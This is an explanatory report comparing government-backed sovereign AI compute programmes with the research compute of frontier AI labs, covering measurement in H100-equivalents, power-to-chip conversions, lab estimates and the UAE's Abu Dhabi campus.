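# State-backed AI computing programmes compared with the research computing of frontier AI labs

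## What counts as a state's computing and how it is measured

Since 2023, governments in the Gulf, Europe and Asia have been paying for or endorsing large collections of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. These programmes are usually called "sovereign AI", and they usually aim to reduce dependence on foreign technology companies. The developers of the most capable models, known as frontier labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI), also use large numbers of these chips. Some serve customers, and the rest are for research: experiments, generating data and training the next model. Comparing a government's computing with a lab's is difficult because governments announce capacity in megawatts, labs rent chips from third parties, and much of what both have announced does not exist yet.

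### Why the number of chips matters

An AI chip is a processor built to do vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. A cluster is a group of these chips, often thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job together. "Compute" means the capacity of these chips to do calculations and, by extension, the chips themselves.

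To test a change to the way a model is trained, a researcher has to train a model with that change, which ties up chips for hours or weeks. With more chips, a lab can run more trials at once, or larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a lab with the equivalent of a million H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. A lab that is short of chips cannot quickly fix the shortage by spending more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy, even though chips and computing time already take 54% to 62% of spending at the leading companies whose breakdown is known. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since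 2024, so a chip count is of little use without a date.

### What makes a programme sovereign

A sovereign compute programme is AI computing that a government owns, funds, buys access to, or sponsors through a state-owned company. That is loose enough to cover both a university machine and a gigawatt campus in the desert. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has written down a more exact rule. To enter CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project has to pass three tests:

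- **Material support.** The government has signed or published something that commits it (a law, a contract, even a memorandum of understanding) and has also contributed something: public money, a sovereign wealth fund's investment, land, a tax credit. A minister's praise in a press release is not enough.
- **Sovereign intent.** The project has the explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for security, for the economy, or for the country's language and culture.
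- **Substance.** The project involves AI infrastructure, a model or a dataset. For infrastructure with a published budget, governments must put in at least $2 million.

Computing projects must also be located in the country, or in the region for a shared programme such as the EU's. They must date from December 2022 or later, unless an older facility has received new AI investment since then. CNAS excludes the United States and China because it wants to track other countries.

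CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 that rule yielded 184 projects, 41 of them new since January, in 67 countries. The index's public page, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 185 and classes 59% as infrastructure. So only about 110 are computing programmes, and the others build models or datasets.

The number of entries in the CNAS index is a poor guide to the amount of state-backed computing. CNAS set its $2 million minimum low to avoid excluding poorer countries, so the index includes both a French machine with 112 AMD chips and a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of all disclosed investment, a total that combines money already spent with money governments have only signalled. A sufficiently valuable land grant with the right strategic purpose could also bring a privately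 owned data centre into the index, even if the state owned none of its chips.

### Owner, operator and user

In an invented example, the investment fund of a country called Norvia buys 10,000 chips and holds title to them, which makes it the owner. An American cloud company installs the chips near Norvia's capital, keeps them running and sells time on them, which makes it the operator. The users are an AI lab, which signs a five-year contract for 8,000 of the chips, and Norvia's universities and ministries, which share the other 2,000.

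Norvia's minister can truthfully announce a national supercomputer of 10,000 chips. The cloud company can add those 10,000 to its fleet, and the lab can add 8,000 of them to its own total. The three announcements add up to 28,000 chips, but the building holds only 10,000.

CNAS lists a government department as the sponsor and owner of Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. It lists the American company Oracle as the operator and the Emirati group G42 as the provider of the underlying infrastructure. The labs often rent their hardware, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

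Public trackers credit computing to different parties. CNAS would log the whole Norvian project as Norvia's. The *Compute Index* (2026) from the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, counts clusters by owner or operator and gives tenants no separate entry, so that no chip appears twice. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing the AI industry has, counts by user in its figures for the labs and would credit the lab with 8,000 chips. All three methods are defensible, but the same chips can appear under a state in one table and under a lab in another, and a reader comparing the tables will not notice. A comparison with a lab's research should use the user's share, which for the Norvian state is 2,000 chips.

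### The H100-equivalent

A new AI chip can be several times as fast as one from two or three years earlier, so chip counts alone are a poor measure of computing power. They are commonly converted to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. AI work tolerates low-precision numbers, which chips process faster, and 8 bits is now common both for training at the major labs and for inference, the running of finished models. "Dense" means that the chip performs every calculation. Nvidia's headline figures are often twice as high because they assume that half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

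The H100's dense figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The H200 has the same processor with more memory, and the GH200 combines that processor with an ordinary Nvidia CPU, so each counts as about 1 H100e.

The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Nvidia's specification for a rack of 72 GB200s is 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with zero-skipping. Without zero-skipping, the speed is half that, or 5,000 trillion per chip, which is 2.53 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the same factor. Nvidia lists the same 8-bit speed for a GB300 rack, so the factor is also about 2.5 for that chip, which improves on the GB200 in memory and 4-bit arithmetic.

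Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can reverse a ranking. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) lists 23,536 GH200s for Germany's public supercomputer JUPITER. That is about 23,500 H100e. The American cloud company Lambda runs a cluster with fewer than half as many chips, 10,000 GB300s, but it comes to about 25,300 H100e.

Chips from other makers convert the same way, with more guesswork. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 about two-thirds of an H100e. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) doubles the chip's 16-bit speed, which puts it at just under 0.8 H100e.

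All of these figures are theoretical peak speeds. A chip reaches its peak only while data arrives as fast as it can calculate, and for many jobs memory is the bottleneck. Whether memory limits a job depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines as the amount of calculation per byte moved. Chips with the same H100e rating can also rent for different prices. In surveys from August 2025 cited by Epoch AI, an hour cost $1.30 on an H100 and $1.60 on an H200, which share one rating, and $3.30 on a GB200 and $3.96 on a GB300, which share another. Renters paid at least 20% more for the second chip in each pair, presumably in large part for its memory.

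Epoch AI has since built a second index, which adds memory and the links between chips to raw speed. *AI chips* reports that, on this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute alone. If that is right, H100e figures overstate the capacity of older chips, at least for running agents. These include the GH200s that fill several of Europe's biggest public research machines.

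The unit also leaves out how the chips are networked and how much they are used. Ten thousand chips in one hall have the same rating as ten thousand spread over twenty campuses, though only those in the single hall can easily train one large model. A chip that sits unused between grant rounds counts as much as one in constant use.

### From megawatts to chips

Plenty of announcements give only electrical power. Turning megawatts into chips means working out how much power each chip brings with it, and Epoch AI publishes the ingredients. For the GB300 the steps run like this:

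1. Divide the power of a full server among its chips: 1,944 watts each.
2. Add about 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, to get 2,216 watts. This is IT power.
3. Divide a megawatt by 2,216 watts: about 450 chips.
4. Multiply by 2.53: about 1,140 H100e.

A data centre also needs power for cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the building's total power divided by its IT power, and Epoch AI allows for a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. If the megawatt in the press release is total power, it supports roughly 265 to 410 chips instead of 450.

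| Chip | IT power per chip (watts) | Chips per MW of IT power | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e per MW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,454 | 690 | 690 | 400–630 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 480 | 1,210 | 710–1,100 |
| GB300 | 2,216 | 450 | 1,140 | 670–1,040 |

A figure of "100 megawatts" could mean 40,000 H100e (older chips, total power, wasteful cooling) or 120,000 (GB200s, IT power). Often nobody outside the company knows whether a figure refers to total power or IT power. Epoch AI was only 90% confident that even OpenAI's published figures refer to IT power. Dividing a data centre's total power by the rated power of one chip overstates the number of chips about twofold, because the data centre draws roughly double what its chips do.

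Saudi Arabia's Humain has given both the power and the chip count for one plan, which is up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 GPUs. That is 3,111 watts per chip, far above anything in the table. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes two phases that explain the high figure. The first is 14 megawatts for about 6,000 B300s, or 2,333 watts each. The second is 70 megawatts for roughly 21,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, or 3,333 watts each.

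The B300 is closely related to the GB300 but used in a different server, and 2,333 watts per chip is only 5% above the GB300's IT power. The 14 megawatts are therefore probably either IT power or the total for a building with very efficient cooling. At a PUE of 1.7, 14 megawatts would support about 3,700 chips instead of 6,000. The choice of generation matters even more. Applying the B300's rate to all 84 megawatts would give 36,000 chips, a third too many, and applying the H100's rate would give 58,000. All of these figures count physical chips, and converting them to H100e would require a separate factor for each generation.

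### Announced, installing, deployed

The State of AI Report's index classes each cluster's chips as "announced", "installing" or "deployed". Announced chips have only been promised, installing chips are arriving or being fitted, and deployed chips are running. The index applies these labels fairly strictly. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs in a single quarter to a site in Abilene, Texas, that it leases to OpenAI, but the index still lists them as installing because delivery does not prove that they are running. An upgrade of 1,920 chips to Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 was due in the first half of 2026. That period passed without confirmation of the upgrade, and the chips are still listed as announced.

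Entries can also return to an earlier status. In July, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) listed 13,800 chips belonging to the French company Mistral as going live. The October list changed their status back to installing because there was no confirmation that they were operating.

Far more chips have been announced than deployed. As of 1 July 2026, Air Street Press counted 100,128 GB200 and GB300 chips deployed, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so under 5% of the total were running. By 1 October, the index listed 550,000 deployed at one private site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, based on a post by Elon Musk.

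A table of known clusters will tend to overstate the size of governments' computing relative to companies', because public supercomputing centres publish exact counts and companies mostly do not. Where a cloud provider discloses nothing, the index leaves a blank.

CNAS classifies each project, rather than its chips, as announced, in procurement, in development or operational. It counts a project as operational once its services are at least partly available, so an operational project may still have most of its chips on order.

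Sales figures also overstate how much computing is in operation. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

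## How much computing frontier labs use for research

Five labs used about 6 million of the 12 to 16 million H100e that were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. The 6 million figure is the sum of the central estimates in Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, released in September 2026. Labs rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI inferred each lab's figure from its electrical power, spending, known sites or parent company's purchases.

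| Lab | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

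*Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains how Epoch AI calculated the intervals. For each lab, Epoch AI gave every uncertain input a range of values, drew from those ranges many times and recorded the results. The central figure is the median result, and the interval contains 90% of the results. OpenAI's and DeepMind's intervals overlap so much that either lab could have ranked first.

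These figures count chips by user, so chips that Anthropic rents from Google count for Anthropic, not DeepMind. A chip that a lab rents but leaves idle still counts.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: working from electrical power

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It gave the figures as power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI turned the last of these into chips in four steps:

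1. Adjust the 1,900 megawatts for rounding, for errors in OpenAI's own count and for a one-in-ten chance that the figure includes cooling. The middle result is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.
2. Work out which chips use that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumed that each year's new capacity had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, delayed by about a quarter for installation.
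3. Divide the power that goes to each type of chip by the watts that one such chip needs.
4. Convert each count to H100e and add them up, which gives 1.74 million.

That is about 890 H100e per megawatt. A fleet of H100s would have 690 and a fleet of GB300s about 1,140, so the result is plausible for a company that was replacing one generation with the next.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Neither figure is likely to include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips might raise the total by up to 25%, but OpenAI cannot use them for research.

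Anthropic has made no comparable disclosure for 2025. The best figure for its power comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of the year. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It then assumed that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. This averages 865 H100e per megawatt, for a total of 1.19 million H100e.

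Amazon's building programme supports a figure of that size. Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, held around 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably also served Anthropic. Anthropic rents Nvidia and Google chips in addition to these.

Anthropic's spending fits the memo's power figures less well. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's bill, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. Anthropic's use of cheap Trainium chips explains some of the gap. It may also have added much of its capacity late in the year, in which case the annual bill would understate its capacity in December.

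### DeepMind and Meta: dividing up a parent's chips

The main difficulty in estimating Google DeepMind's compute is working out its share of Google's chips. Epoch AI has a fairly good estimate of what Google owned at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assigned DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, to serve businesses that use Gemini models, and 57% of the other half, for research and for Gemini in consumer products. Together these are 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Epoch AI says both percentages involve "significant guesswork", and DeepMind's interval is the widest of the five.

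Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which 1.7 million were running. A large part of them run the recommender system, the software that chooses posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. In early 2025 Meta said that its core business would receive most of that year's capital spending. Some industry analysts guessed on a podcast that the recommender system used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI estimated that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half, with a range from a third to four-fifths, and added roughly 90,000 H100e of rented capacity to the lab's total.

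SpaceXAI's figure is the best supported because SpaceX, its parent, has stated how many chips it runs. Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, together equivalent to 276,000 H100e. The nearby Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to another 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI added a few tens of thousands for smaller sites and cloud rentals. Epoch's announcement gives a total of 615,000 H100e and its methodology page gives 635,000, a small difference given the other uncertainties.

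### How much goes to research

All five totals combine research with inference for customers. For OpenAI in 2024, the split comes from financial documents that investors saw that September and journalists later reported. They show $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure is one year's share of a bill that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion. Training and research then come to $5 billion out of about $6.8 billion, or 74%. Part of the total is a projection, because the documents predate the final quarter of 2024.

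In 2025 OpenAI's customers used a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI puts research and development at about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion compute bill, or roughly half. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) used revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported 33% margin after compute costs to estimate that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference, which would leave 46% for research. When dividing up staff costs in the same article, they assume that inference takes 40% of compute, which would leave 60%. Half is a fair middle figure, and half of 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000.

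OpenAI's split is the best documented of the five. The evidence for two others is thinner:

- **Anthropic.** In December 2025 it projected a gross margin of around 40%, according to Sevilla and colleagues. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that implies about $2.7 billion for serving customers. The remaining $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion compute bill, or 60%, would be research. The *Private Company Research Note* on Anthropic's finances gives the same $4.1 billion for its training spending in 2025.
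- **Google DeepMind.** Alphabet, Google's parent, reports a cost line that consists mostly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development of all kinds. Google also gets its computing far more cheaply, because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for research, or 63% of its total.

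The table below applies three research shares to every lab's computing. The 75% column is close to OpenAI's share in 2024, and the 50% column matches its share in 2025. The 40% column allows for a lab that devotes more of its chips to customers than OpenAI did. Apart from OpenAI's figure at 50%, every number is an extrapolation from OpenAI's accounts.

| Lab, December 2025 | Research at 40% (H100e) | Research at 50% (H100e) | Research at 75% (H100e) |
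|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 700,000 | 870,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 630,000 | 790,000 | 1,190,000 |
| Anthropic | 480,000 | 600,000 | 890,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 400,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 250,000 | 310,000 | 460,000 |

Each lab's total computing is also uncertain. If the research share is fixed at 50%, the interval for OpenAI's total gives a research allocation of about 630,000 to 1.09 million H100e. The method also treats shares of spending as shares of chips, which is accurate only if a lab pays the same rate for both kinds of work.

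The figure for DeepMind may be too low. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's computing. With 3.4 million H100e running, that would be nearly 1.4 million H100e for research alone, more than any figure in the table. Epoch AI considers this estimate hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its compute serves the cloud business, since consumer products and advertising also need chips.

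### What the research chips do

The training run that produces a finished model is a small part of the work. Before it starts, researchers train many smaller models to see which changes help, and repeat the promising experiments at larger scales. They also use existing models to generate training data, and train some models that the company never releases. Much of this work involves running models as well as training them, but in the labs' accounts "inference" means only running models for customers.

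*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of its research compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The $500 million figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI study, which estimated the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

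The largest training run was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, than about the number of calculations. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For example, 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million.

For the other models, Epoch AI started from the number of calculations. Denain and Wu write out a formula for this kind of conversion:

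cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI put GPT-4o's training run at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose it took 2 × 10²⁵, on H100s that cost $2 an hour each and have a 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion calculations per second. If the chips averaged 30% of that peak (their utilisation), the run would need about 19 million chip-hours and cost $37 million, around a tenth of the cost in the GPT-4.5 example.

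The 9.6% depends partly on the guess about how long OpenAI spread its research costs. If OpenAI spread them over three years, research and development come to $6 billion and the final runs' share falls to 8%. If it didn't spread them, the share rises to 12%.

A larger correction is needed to convert shares of spending into shares of calculations. Experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to find bugs, and machines wait between runs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the calculations. They would still be a minority, as Denain and Wu found they were at two much smaller Chinese labs.

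A cluster big enough for one flagship training run would therefore have met only a small part of OpenAI's research needs in 2024.

### Two clusters: Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene

Colossus 2 is probably the better documented of the two largest projects, though its latest chip count comes from a social media post. SpaceX said in its June 2026 share prospectus that it had brought 220,000 chips online there. According to Elon Musk, who runs the company, the site had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s by 25 September. The State of AI Report index lists these 550,000 chips as deployed. At 2.53 H100e each, they come to 1.39 million H100e, more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

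Musk gave dates for another 440,000 GB300s, half in the last days of September and half in November. The index still lists these as announced. They would bring the site to 2.5 million H100e, compared with the 1.8 million or so that Epoch AI forecast by early 2027.

SpaceXAI shares the site with other companies. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month, and the start-up Reflection AI has a smaller contract. If Google's chips are at Colossus 2, as seems likely, SpaceXAI has at most 1.1 million H100e left there, and Anthropic's share, whose size is undisclosed, lowers that further.

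Stargate Abilene is the Texas site where Oracle leases its chips to OpenAI. Crusoe, a data centre developer, built the campus and is the landlord. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had handed over six of the eight buildings.

Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to the campus between June and August, and the total may be higher because that figure covers only one quarter. Oracle did not name the chip, but if they are GB200s or GB300s, they amount to about 330,000 H100e. The full plan is for 450,000 chips, or 1.14 million H100e. The State of AI Report lists the delivered chips as installing, whereas Epoch AI describes the campus as operational, though less powerful than Anthropic's in Indiana. Both can be right if some buildings are running while Oracle installs chips in the others.

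### From December 2025 to late 2026

The estimates for all five labs are almost a year old. Each lab's compute grew three- to sixfold in 2025, so comparing these estimates with a government's chips in December 2026 would overstate the government's computing relative to the labs'. No equally careful estimate exists for late 2026, and every conversion to H100e from here on is an extrapolation.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified to a 2026 compute budget of $50 billion, about three times the company's 2025 spending. If a dollar still bought the same amount of computing, OpenAI would end 2026 with 5.2 million H100e. Third-party forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by then. At that capacity, OpenAI would have 5.3 to 6.4 million H100e if it kept its existing 1.9 GW and filled the rest with chips as efficient as the GB300. Epoch AI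 itself expects roughly fourfold growth, which would give OpenAI 7 million. The lower figures look safer because rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If OpenAI used 50% of its computing for research, a share nobody has confirmed for 2026, it would have 2.6 to 3.5 million H100e for research.

**Anthropic.** The same power forecast would give Anthropic 4.7 to 5.7 million H100e if its new chips match the 977 H100e per megawatt of its Nvidia and Google hardware. Newer evidence suggests a much lower figure. Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls the filing the first largely audited look at its finances. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute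 and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

An amended filing in November added figures for the third quarter. Sacra, which compiles data on private companies, calculates that revenue was 2.08 times the compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Revenue in those quarters was $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion, so the expense was about $5.6 billion and $9.9 billion, which leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic thus spent half as much in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025. That fits the idea that its capacity grew late in 2025, which supports Epoch AI's estimate for December.

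The third-quarter expense rose faster than the number of chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that computing on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than on multi-year ones. A rough conversion treats the two kinds separately:

1. Google's contract with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $5.0 billion over a quarter pays for 0.5 million H100e.
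2. Long-term contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in 2025. Allowing up to $2 for later price rises, the other $4.9 billion pays for 1.1 to 1.7 million H100e.
3. Together that is 1.6 to 2.2 million H100e, on average, from July to September.

Anthropic would have to more than double its fleet in about three months to reach even 4.7 million by the end of December. The power forecast therefore looks too high, unless a lot of capacity arrives at the very end of the year.

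The filing does not show how much of this goes to research, because the expense line combines research with the cost of serving customers. If the gross margin were still 40%, as in 2025, serving customers would have cost $10.2 billion, slightly more than the whole line, so the margin has probably risen. Research would account for 31% of the spending at a 60% margin and 48% at a 70% margin. These illustrative shares imply 0.5 to 1.1 million H100e for research, compared with about 0.7 million in December 2025, based on the 60% research share implied by that year's accounts. On these figures, most of Anthropic's new computing has gone to serving customers.

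Some of Anthropic's chips would be hard to move to research. Epoch AI notes that a lab may have no operational control over the chips that a cloud company uses to serve the lab's models through its marketplace. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them.

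For DeepMind and Meta, the table below assumes that compute tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI expects the world's stock of compute to do. This assumption doesn't account for either company's own decisions. SpaceXAI's row covers only Colossus 2, excluding the chips that Google rents.

| Lab, late 2026 (extrapolated) | Basis | All compute (million H100e) | Assumed research share | Research (million H100e) |
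|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planned spending, power forecasts, growth trend | 5.2–7.0 | 50% | 2.6–3.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Threefold growth | 4.7 | 50% | 2.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Threefold growth | 3.0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | Third-quarter spending | 1.6–2.2 | 31–48% | 0.5–1.1 |
| SpaceXAI | Reported chips at Colossus 2 | up to 1.1 | 50% | up to 0.6 |

Like governments, the labs have announced far more computing than they run. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a compute spending target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The lease is for five times the power of all the computing OpenAI had at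 the end of 2025.

Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion in its November filing. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports that part of that money is for Anthropic Direct, dedicated infrastructure that the company expects to replace its expensive short-term rentals. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* describes an OpenAI document for investors that projects 30 GW for OpenAI by 2030 and 7 to 8 GW for Anthropic by the end of 2027. Comparisons with government programmes should treat planned capacity and chips already running separately.

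## The UAE's campus and the US licences it depends on

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building an AI campus in the desert outside Abu Dhabi that the US government has called the largest outside the United States. By early December 2026, two buildings were finished, and the developer was only beginning to test them. The land and the construction company are Emirati, but the chips and most of the intended users are American. US officials decide which companies may receive the chips.

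### Five gigawatts planned, 200 megawatts built

The presidents of the UAE and the US unveiled the campus in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres on ten square miles, running on nuclear, solar and gas power. At the end of that year, OpenAI's computing worldwide used 1.9 GW.

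A 5 GW campus would also need a large share of the UAE's electricity. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide to the power industry, cites an estimate that all the country's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 340 megawatts and roughly 2% of its electricity. Running at full power all year, the campus would need 44 terawatt-hours, or nearly 30% of the country's present supply. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives a similar figure, a quarter of current demand.

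Only 1 GW of the campus's 5 GW has a named customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi as part of Stargate, the company's data centre programme, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. OpenAI's partners are the Emirati group G42, Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. A G42 executive quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* spoke of "deep discussions" about the other 4 GW with American hyperscalers, the companies that own very large cloud data centres.

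| Part of the campus | Size | Builder | Owner of the chips | User | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Khazna, a G42 company | Probably G42 | OpenAI | Buildings finished, testing begun |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | Khazna | Probably G42 | OpenAI | Builders mobilising for the next phase |
| Rest of the campus | 4 GW | G42 | Not announced | US hyperscalers, if talks succeed | Planned |

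### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, backs G42, and G42's subsidiary Khazna develops the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Oracle's role is less clear. It leases its own chips to OpenAI in Abilene and could do the same in Abu Dhabi, or it could operate G42's chips instead. Epoch AI leaves open whether G42, Oracle or both hold the right to import the chips.

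The first phase therefore probably has an Emirati owner, with OpenAI as the user. It would amount to only about 4% to 5% of the computing that OpenAI probably has in late 2026.

Sources differ on how much of the computing the Emiratis keep. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the campus's computing is for US hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers". *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) describes an arrangement in which 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips may be imported each year, with 20% guaranteed to G42 and the rest going to American companies. If the chips were GB300s, G42's 100,000 would come to 253,000 H100e a year and the American companies' 400,000 to about a million.

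The 20% is the most G42 may keep, and none of it is guaranteed to Emirati users. If G42 rents its chips to OpenAI, the Emirati state gets rent but no computing. But G42's cloud business, Core42, could qualify as an approved provider and sell computing time to ministries and universities. OpenAI's announcement offers the country nationwide access to ChatGPT and help with using OpenAI's tools in government, health care and schools, but sets aside no chips for Emirati researchers.

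### The first phase, ten weeks late

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the managing director of Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June 2026 the target had slipped to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

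On 8 December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test a finished building's equipment before customers rely on it. Commissioning is at least ten weeks behind the target set a year earlier, a small delay for a large building site in a country that came under missile attack in the same year.

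The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the capacity due in 2026 at 500 megawatts. The ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, gave the figure as 200 megawatts in May, as did Khazna in December. The 500-megawatt figure is probably a mistake or includes other sites.

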